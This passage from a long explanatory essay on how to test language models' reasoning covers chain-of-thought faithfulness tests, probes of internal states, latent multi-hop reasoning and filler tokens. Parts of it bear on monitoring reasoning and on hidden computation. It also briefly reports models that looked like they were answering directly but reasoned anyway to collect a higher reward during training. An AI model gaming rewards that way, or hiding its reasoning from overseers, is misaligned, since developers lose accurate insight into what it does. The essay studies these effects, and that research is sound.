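| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups, and possibly some harder ones |
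| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P: problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by writing *t* tokens. There is also a ceiling. A Turing machine can reproduce whatever the transformer does with *t*(*n*) tokens in roughly *t*(*n*)² + *n*² steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

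TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²),

where TIME is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in that many steps, and CoT is the class that a transformer can solve by writing that many tokens.

These results concern inputs of unlimited length. The constructions use an idealised transformer and show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. The 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain of thought lets them simulate any Turing machine.

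A tester who forbids written reasoning on a task with a long series of dependent steps may therefore be taking away computation that the task requires. The tungsten question is too short for the theorem to settle, so a tester has to find out by experiment whether a particular model can recall two numbers and add them at once.

Safety testers have another reason to allow tools. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. A real attacker would let the model reason at length, search the web and run programs. If the institute forbids these things and the model fails, it may wrongly judge a dangerous system safe. The institute should therefore try to elicit the most the system can do.

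The safety argument depends on how much harm each error would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same trade-off in research on animals, where strict standards of evidence lead researchers to miss real abilities and loose ones lead them to report false ones. Jonathan Birch argues that when a policy depends on the answer, animal welfare scientists should weigh the consequences of both mistakes. In the break-in test, missing a real ability is the worse mistake. For a hospital deciding whether a model can check drug doses, it is worse to credit an ability the model lacks, so the hospital needs a test that guards against that. The argument is sound for tests of danger, but it doesn't show that every score should credit the most a system can do.

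A system may also pass for reasons that won't recur in use, such as finding the published answer to the question through web search. Defenders can reply that such a test was unlike real use, where people bring problems nobody has solved for them, and that the tester should block the page but keep the search tool. That seems right, but the score still depends on both the scaffold and the model, so anyone who reports it has to name them both.

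### Suspect the test when a model fails

Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers rarely question a bad result. They want testers to look first for causes of failure outside the ability being tested, and they describe three such causes in the 2026 version of their paper.

One view concerns auxiliary task demands. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

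Another is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. Requiring an immediate answer imposes such a limit, and letting the model write out its reasoning is one way to lift it. Millière and Rathkopf used another, running an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and with more it favoured "glow sticks". One sentence is thin evidence, but the demonstration separates the effect of extra computation from that of written text, which are combined when a model reasons in writing.

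The remaining cause is interference inside the model. A transformer trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock face, can learn a general method for adding and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with that method.

Hu and Frank measured how much of a low score comes from the test, using 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, models had to produce the answer themselves in one version of the test, while in the less demanding version they only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Some problems had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

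For tests scored right or wrong, Hu and Frank converted each accuracy *p* into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They defined the demand gap as the log odds on the less demanding version minus the log odds on the more demanding one. If a small model gets 60 per cent right on the less demanding version and 30 per cent on the other, its gap is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 1.25. A large model that gets 90 and 80 per cent has a gap of about 0.81, so the added demand reduces the small model's log odds more.

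The gap shrank significantly with model size for analogy, grammar and word prediction, three of the four abilities Hu and Frank tested. On problems like the coat the trend was not significant, and the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested ten training snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model on analogy and word prediction. It did well on the less demanding versions earlier in training than on the more demanding ones. A demanding test can therefore make an ability seem absent from smaller or less-trained models that already have some of it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the same demands may be trivial for current ones.

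It isn't always obvious which version of a test is harder. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing between them, perhaps because some of the wrong options were deliberately hard to reject.

In the best-known animal case, dogs followed the moving container instead of the reward. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) found in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs* that a moving container lowers dogs' scores even when the dogs can see where the reward goes. Dogs are normally good at this easier, visible task, so their failures with the container are poor evidence that they lose track of hidden things.

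Other tests don't require the dog to search. *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* reports that dogs looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, and when an object seemed to have changed colour or size while out of sight. Both results suggest the dogs still expected the original object to be there.

The container may also have raised scores. Some early experiments reported that dogs passed the test, but later work suggested that those dogs had used the position of the container or the experimenter as a clue. Removing the container therefore removes both a distraction and a clue. Removing a model's written reasoning may create the same problem.

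If testers can blame every failure on the test, no failure will ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf consider a narrower form of this objection, that a model whose memorised answers override its method for addition may simply have a fragile ability. They reply that researchers can isolate the method inside the network, so it exists even when something else suppresses its output. This is a good answer for modular addition, where researchers have found the method. For tasks where they haven't, a claim of hidden ability needs other support, such as success on a fairer version of the test.

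People may also disagree about which skills count as part of an ability. One test of analogy is to work out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models can't do reliably without a tool such as a program. Letting the model run a program would test that reply, but anyone who wants to exclude easier routes would count the program as one.

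### Different processes, same answers

Bruner and colleagues trained 21 monkeys in much the same way on 40 matching problems. Eleven memorised the displays, and ten matched the sample. Neither group learned faster, so their progress on ordinary trials did not distinguish them.

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that a score can't establish which process produced it. *Position* recommends describing abilities in a way that leaves the process open. For example, adult meerkats give injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, a model that passes tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs could be said to have a "functional theory of mind" until someone finds out how it passes.

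A model that lacks the machinery for a task might give the same wrong answer as one in which something else suppresses that machinery. Telling them apart may require measurements inside the system. Millière and Rathkopf argue that interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, can in principle do this. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) argues that researchers can learn about linguistic competence by controlling what a model learns from and by intervening on its internal states.

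Bruner and colleagues, however, told the two groups of monkeys apart using only a behavioural test, in which they left out the sample. When they later presented the pictures in every combination, so that memorising a display no longer worked, the monkeys that had memorised switched to matching and became just as accurate. A critic could conclude that behaviour leaves the process uncertain only until someone designs a better experiment.

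But an experimenter has to think of the rival process before designing a trial to expose it. That was easy with 40 fixed displays. A language model learns from a great deal of text and may pick up shortcuts no tester has imagined, so internal measurements could reveal something that behavioural controls would miss.

These measurements can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge that researchers can sometimes read information out of a network that makes little use of it. Finding 74 inside a model would not prove that the model used it to reach 80. As with written steps, a better test is to change the value and see whether the answer changes, but this requires access to the model's internal states. Hu and Frank had to leave out commercial models because they couldn't get even the token probabilities their method required, which reveal much less than internal states do.

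### Questions that experiments can answer

Some of this disagreement is about purpose. No experiment can show that a company choosing a coding agent and a scientist studying memory should want the same score. But each position also relies on claims about how models behave, and researchers can test those:

- **Do the written steps produce the answer?** If they only accompany it, removing them should cost nothing.
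- **Does removing the steps give a clean test?** Anyone who wants to exclude an easier route needs a direct-answer condition that takes away the notes and nothing else. It may also take away computation, and some experimenters have tried to separate the two with filler tokens (text that says nothing about the problem, such as a row of dots). Written reasoning can also lower a score, in which case the direct answer is the better guide to what the model can do.
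- **Can a default response explain the score?** A default could earn marks without the ability, or hide an ability that is there.
- **Do a model's reports about itself rest on its own outputs?** A model might have privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. If it only rereads what it has written, its reports can't replace internal measurements.
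- **What do tool calls contribute?** A program may carry out a calculation that the model planned, or a search may simply find the answer.
- **Do methods made for animals work on language models?** Rane and colleagues tried theirs on transitive inference, which means working out how two things rank from how each compares with others. Controls for posture and movement may not have an equivalent for a system that produces text.

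## Do the written steps produce the answer?

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. One replaces the reasoning with filler tokens, and the other three alter the reasoning itself. Later researchers have adapted these tests.

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short. The experimenter keeps the first few sentences, deletes the rest and asks the model to answer immediately. If the answer changes, it depended on something in the deleted part. If it stays the same wherever the cut is made, it probably didn't depend on the written steps.

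Another test is to insert a mistake into the model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population with at least four, which is 7.2 per cent. The experimenters changed the 24 in its reasoning to 20 and let it continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. When an answer changes like this, it depends on the written reasoning, whereas an unchanged answer suggests that the reasoning didn't produce it.

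Paraphrasing tests whether a model's choice of words or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss. Another model rewords the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continues from there. If accuracy falls, the answer depended partly on the wording. If accuracy holds, either the answer depended on the text's meaning or it didn't depend on the text at all, so this test is only useful alongside tests that cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it.

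### What the first tests found

Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They summarised the cutting and mistake tests with a number between 0 and 1. Let *m*(*s*) be the share of cases in which the model still gives its original answer when only a fraction *s* of the reasoning comes before the cut or the mistake. Then

reliance = ∫₀¹ (1 − *m*(*s*)) d*s*.

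Zero means that the damage never changed the answer.

| Questions | Reliance (cutting) | Reliance (mistakes) | % correct without reasoning | % correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
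| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10 per cent of the time on the three science sets. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy on almost all tasks.

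The logic questions show why a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised the score by only one point, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other question set except algebra. The reasoning led to wrong answers about as often as to right ones.

Reliance also depended on model size. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues then tested addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, and found that reasoning changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This would be expected if a model relies on its written reasoning only when it can't already do the task. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

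### Models that repair the damage

The reasoning in those experiments averaged four sentences. Current systems write much more, which gives them room to go back and correct a mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve, including 600 in mathematics. They altered each model's reasoning at one of five points, then had the model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were wrong steps or false mathematical facts, and one was a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. One model, whose reasoning about a digit problem had been interrupted by a passage about slavery, wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem.

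If an evaluator edits a model's written steps and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the steps, or it may have used them and corrected the edit. For example, if the evaluator changes tungsten's atomic number from 74 to 73 and the model still answers 80, it may have written "wait, tungsten is 74" before answering.

The length of the reasoning suggests that the models did not ignore the content of the steps. In eight of the nine models, inserting a wrong step made the reasoning roughly 9 to 32 per cent longer, not counting the inserted text. A correct step written by another model added less in all eight. If the models had ignored the content, a wrong step should not have lengthened the reasoning more than a correct one.

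Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, unlike in the 2023 experiments. Von Recum and colleagues trace this to the loss of expressions of doubt, which normally made up about 15 per cent of sentences. Paraphrasing cut that to about 7 per cent, and the models continued in the same confident style. Accuracy may therefore drop after paraphrasing because the original wording contained reminders to check, rather than a hidden code.

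Cutting the text can also mislead. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents in a fixed series of steps. Stopping it after the second step reduced accuracy from 78.1 to 32.6 per cent. That is below the 44.7 per cent that models averaged with no documents, so the cut probably left the system stuck partway through a required format. Inserting a mistake into the steps reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 64.1 per cent of its original value, but changed that of three Claude models by only a few per cent. The Claude models may have ignored the steps or corrected the mistake, and accuracy alone can't show which.

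### Changing a step to get a particular answer

A more informative test changes a step so that it leads to a different answer known in advance. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small models lists of facts about made-up names. To answer a question, a model had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, writing down each name it reached. When they replaced a written name with another, the model with 4 billion parameters gave the answer that the new name implied in 88.2 per cent of cases. A model merely confused by the edit would seldom give exactly that answer.

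They also left the text unchanged and altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. They took activations from a run in which the step named something else and inserted them where the model had written the original name. The model then gave the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when they inserted the activations at a random place.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model uses its steps. The gap between the two measures may partly arise because replacing activations at one layer is a weaker intervention, which leaves the original values in earlier layers, where the model can still use them. On either measure, most of the steps affected the answer. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figure from replacing activations fell from 68.4 per cent on two-step chains to 29.7 per cent on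 six-step chains.

Some steps affect the answer less than others. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that replacing a single step with unrelated text lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points if the answer already seemed settled when the model wrote the step, and by about 2 points for other steps in the same chains. Even those other steps were rarely indispensable, so an evaluator who corrupts one at random will often see no effect.

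### Reading the answer from inside the model

A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as a model's final answer, from the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when they cut off the text and made it answer. They also compared the prediction with the report of a separate model, which read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

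On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start, long before a reader could tell the answer from the text. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90 per cent.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe instead started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that they improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its activations.

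Much of the text on the easy questions was not needed to reach the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident, the model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. But an early prediction is not always final. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that was right for version 2 of the language. The model then wrote that the question was about version 3, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer.

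A probe may also detect only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where a model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that name 96.6 per cent of the time. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. On MMLU, however, Han and colleagues found that a reasoning model's final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Their objection therefore doesn't overturn the MMLU result in *Reasoning Theater*, where forced answers also agreed with the probe.

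Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a model's activations to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards the other choice, which changed what the model did in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

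### How far ahead models plan

Choosing a tool or recalling a fact takes few steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probes on 12 kinds of task, including some with many steps that depend on one another. In one of these, the model had to say whether a certain digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a long string. The whole string was in the prompt, so in principle the model could have worked out the answer before writing anything.

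The model evidently had not worked out the answer before it finished counting. While it was counting, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, and it jumped above 90 per cent only once the model had dealt with the last digit. A probe can miss information that is there, but the models also did little better than guess when they answered without written steps, which supports the same conclusion.

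On general knowledge, Xu and colleagues found early signs of the answer, but these were vague, and predictions from them were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply directly. They also tried skipping the reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With their stricter setting, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 12.4 per cent of MMLU questions and none of the digit-counting ones, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The model relied on the written steps in the counting task, but they contributed very little to its answers on some of the knowledge questions.

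### Joining two facts without writing the link

The shortest task in which one step depends on another is a two-hop question, such as "What is the last letter of the capital of Texas?" The model has to identify the capital as Austin, then find that Austin ends in "n". If it replies "n" immediately, it may have retrieved Austin internally and used it, which would mean it can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer.

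The model may also have taken a shortcut. Eight of the 50 US state capitals end in "e", so a model asked for the last letter of each state's capital would score 16 per cent by always answering "e". Training text can provide other shortcuts. Many documents mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model asked who married the song's performer could have learned to go straight from the song to Ono, answering correctly without retrieving John Lennon or combining any facts.

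*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* ruled out these routes by using invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 sets of three names, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. They trained four models on both facts in every set, putting the two facts in separate documents. For 450 sets, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without written steps, to teach them to join the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 sets.

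The four models could recall the separate facts, and most could combine them if they wrote the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance.

Changing how the models learned the facts changed the result:

| Where the two facts came from | Result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
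| Both invented, given together in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one already known from ordinary training | About 20% correct |

The last row is the best evidence that a model can join facts internally. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have connected the person to Scala's creator. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It would have scored around 64 per cent if it had always joined the facts it recalled, but it did so in roughly a third of the possible cases.

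One explanation for the failures is that a model looks up facts in particular layers. If it finds the spouse in layer 20 but stores the spouse's birthplace in layer 10, it has the name too late to look up the birthplace. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general problem for standard transformers. But chance alone should put about half the facts in the right order, and the models with two invented facts scored far below 50 per cent. Training the facts into the right layers didn't help either.

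Balesni, Korbak and Evans suspect that a model represents a name differently when producing it and when using it to look something up. Fu and colleagues found something similar in transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. A probe could recover the linking name almost perfectly after one pass, but the name's representation was poorly aligned with the one the model uses when that name appears as input. Writing the name down solves this mismatch, because the model then processes it as input like any other word.

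Newer models are much better at answering multi-hop questions without written steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used real facts in unusual combinations, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent with filler tokens before the answer and 46 per cent without them. Later in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put that model's limit at roughly four or five hops, based on less systematic trials.

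Adding two recalled numbers is easier than following a chain of lookups, because neither number depends on the other. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro, without written steps, correctly answered 91.5 per cent of questions that asked for the sum of an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. So a recent model that writes 74 and 6 before answering 80 may not have needed to write those numbers to reach the answer.

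### An example with conflicting results

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 questions under three conditions. These numbers are invented:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model writes its own steps | 85 |
| The evaluator corrupts one step and the model continues | 83 |
| The model writes no steps | 40 |

The model gives 45 fewer correct answers without the written steps, so it seems to need them. But their content seems to make little difference, since corrupting a step reduces the number of correct answers by only two.

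The results are compatible. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) calls a step necessary if corrupting it would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A model could recover from the loss of any one step, by correcting the mistake or finding the same value elsewhere in the text, and still need its reasoning as a whole. But the model may not need the content of its reasoning. Writing might help by giving it more computation, or the model might know more than 40 of the answers but fail to give them in the required form when it can't write first.

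To test whether the written steps produce the answer, the evaluator can change a value near the end of the reasoning, everywhere it appears, so that it implies a different answer. The evaluator then deletes what follows and asks for the answer immediately, so the model has no room to correct the change in writing. Computer programs suit this test well because every change has exactly one correct result. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes changing a variable in a model's written trace of a program.

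The test also needs a harmless edit for comparison, as in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026). If rewording a step without changing its meaning also alters the answers, the model is reacting to the interruption.

Suppose the harmless edit leaves 84 answers correct, while the changed value leads to the new answer on 75 questions and the original answer on 10. The model is then using the content of the text. To see how it still got 83 answers right after the earlier corruption, the evaluator can let it continue writing after the changed value. If it writes a correction and returns to the original answer, it was repairing the damage. If it reaches the new answer, the earlier corruption had probably affected a step that didn't matter or a value that the model could find elsewhere.

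If the model instead keeps its original answer on 80 questions, it isn't using the changed value. The evaluator should check the 60 failures in the no-steps condition for answers in the wrong format, and replace the reasoning with filler tokens. If the score returns to about 85 with filler, the model needed the extra computation, not the content of the reasoning.

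## Is a test without written reasoning a clean control?

A direct-answer condition is a fair control only if it removes the written reasoning and changes nothing else. Both requirements are hard to meet, because many models keep writing out their reasoning after being told to stop, and removing the text also removes the computation the model does while generating it.

### Getting a model to answer at once

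The easiest way to prevent written reasoning is to instruct the model to answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a prompt that ended, "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop." The model complied, and in one experiment it produced 71,000 replies with no hidden reasoning tokens.

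Other models write out reasoning despite their instructions, and discarding those replies can overstate how accurate the model is without written reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a run of counting numbers after each arithmetic problem and then give the answer. It wrote out reasoning in 61 per cent of its replies. Its accuracy was 67 per cent in the remaining replies, but only 57 or 58 per cent when the researchers prevented it from writing out reasoning.

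Discarding replies that contain written reasoning can raise a model's score, probably because the model breaks the rule against written reasoning more often on hard questions, so the remaining test is easier. Suppose a model can correctly answer 45 of 50 easy questions and 10 of 50 hard ones without written reasoning, a true score of 55 per cent. If it reasons in writing on 10 of the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones, the tester keeps 40 easy questions with about 36 correct answers and 10 hard ones with about 2. The score rises to 38 out of 50, or 76 per cent.

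Baherwani and colleagues prevented written reasoning by starting the model's reply with "Answer:", so that it had to continue with the answer. Opus 4.5 then reasoned in less than half a per cent of its replies. Some companies don't let outsiders start a model's reply, and Opus 4.6 is one of the models affected. It reasoned in about 90 per cent of its replies, so its apparent gain of 30 points from the counting numbers is based on the remaining tenth.

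Even a bare answer can take more than one run of the model. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which usually means several tokens, and each run can read the digits already written. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited replies to 32 tokens on some benchmarks, and acknowledges that a reply of *m* tokens takes *m* runs. That limit leaves ample room for an intermediate step such as "74 + 6 = 80".

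Many current models have a switch that turns reasoning off, but it often works only partly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. With reasoning on, the model averaged 11,394 tokens per problem and got 63 per cent right. With reasoning off, it still averaged 4,062 tokens and got 24 per cent right. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with reasoning switched off gave longer replies than an ordinary model with no reasoning mode, and that these replies still contained words typical of reflection. A tester who relies on the switch may be comparing long reasoning with short reasoning.

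Further training can make the leak worse. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes a case where replies in the no-reasoning mode received a higher reward and were identified by how they began. A model could begin a reply in the right way, reason anyway and still earn the higher reward. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models whose no-reasoning scores rose after reinforcement learning and attributes a large part of the improvement to leaked reasoning. A developer who looked only at the score could mistake that improvement for a new ability to answer without written reasoning.

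Testers can also show the model a few solved questions that go straight to the answer. Leaving these out can make a test misleading. On four-digit multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B scored 0 per cent with no examples and 90.6 per cent with ten. Ten examples can't teach a model to multiply, so the zero probably reflects how it replied rather than what it could work out. The same model scored 99.3 per cent with ten examples when a commercial service ran it instead of the researchers' own machines.

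### Dots in place of reasoning

Suppose the model does answer immediately. It has lost the content of its reasoning, and it has also lost the extra runs that came with writing. Filler tokens are supposed to give back the runs without the content. Let *D* be the score for direct answers, *F* the score with filler and *R* the score with written reasoning of the same length as the filler. Then

*R* − *D* = (*F* − *D*) + (*R* − *F*).

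The first bracket should show what the extra space contributes, and the second what the content contributes. This works only if the filler does nothing except take up space.

In 2023, a test without written reasoning seemed to be a clean control. In the study described in the previous section, Lanham and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with strings of dots, ranging from no dots up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any of their eight question sets, and it fell slightly on some, such as TruthfulQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such strings in training. Since the dots did not improve accuracy, the 15-point gain from written reasoning on the algebra problems appeared to come entirely from the content of the reasoning.

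Kshitij Sachan's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reached the same result with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, using filler such as "a b c d e". A commenter on the post argued that this should be expected because text that is the same for every question contains no information about any of them.

That is true of the text, but the model also computes something at each dot, and later positions can read the results. It can't feed a result back in as the next input, as it does when it writes "74", because the next input is another dot whatever the model has computed. Dots therefore allow more computation in parallel but, unlike written reasoning, don't lengthen the chain of computation.

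*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* makes this argument, which implies that filler could help a model check many combinations at once but could not replace written notes in a long series of swaps, like the one with the five cups and the ball. Even in theory, filler is an incomplete substitute for written reasoning because it matches the length without allowing as many sequential steps.

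### A small model that learned to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) chose a puzzle called 3SUM because parallel computation should help with it. The model is given a list of small groups of digits and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each total. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

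A list of 12 entries contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. With enough dots, the model can add a different pair at each one. In the next layer, it can check whether any other entry completes one of those pairs. Filler tokens suit this work because no pair's sum depends on another's.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of six, it learned the puzzle with or without dots. On lists of 12, it got 100 per cent right with dots. Without dots it got 66 per cent, which is close to guessing on these lists, even though that version had five times as many passes through the training data.

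The model needed a mix of training examples to learn to use the dots. Half contained dots, and the other half contained the sums of the pairs, written out in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. It also failed to learn to use dots from written reasoning in which each step depended on earlier results. Ordinary human reasoning mostly takes that form, so the researchers thought the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They saw no reason in principle why later models could not benefit.

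### Large models that needed no special training

Later models did benefit from filler tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) credit Greenblatt with the first results on commercial systems. For example, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, the model solved 77 per cent of competition mathematics problems without filler. Putting 10 counting numbers before the answer raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, 100 raised it by about 10, and 500 raised it by 12. Increasing the count to 1,000 brought no further gain.

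Brauer and colleagues studied two large models whose internal states are open to researchers, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters). Neither had been through the reward training that produces reasoning models. They used four tasks, one of which includes adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Each prompt began with five solved examples containing the same filler as the question, and asked for only the answer.

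| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, no filler → filler | Kimi K2, no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in an unnamed word | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50; cad = 2 × bec − 21; what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

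The equations are the most telling case because the model doesn't have to recall anything that isn't in the prompt, which also includes some irrelevant variables. In the example, it has to double 50 and subtract 21 to get 79, then double 79 and subtract 29 to get 129. These few steps can fit within DeepSeek V3's 60 or so layers, which would explain how extra room could help without adding depth.

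For the one-fact sums, the researchers kept only facts that the model had recalled correctly at least three times out of four when asked about each one alone, so its failures when answering directly were mostly not due to gaps in knowledge. On the two-fact sums, counting numbers turned about 9 per cent of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was only three points, so they must have turned many others from right to wrong.

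Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet in order all helped about equally on the one-fact sums, while scrambled numbers or letters left accuracy about 10 points lower. Filler before the question didn't help. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, which does have reasoning training, when the researchers suppressed its reasoning with an empty reasoning section. Its accuracy on equations rose from 31 to 46 per cent. But Qwen 3 480B gained only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition, so not every large model can use filler.

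### Numbers at the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the models were doing at the dots. This method takes a model's activations partway through its layers and shows which token they predict most strongly. On the two-fact sums, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. Their total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. For the tungsten question, the order would be 74, then 6, then 80.

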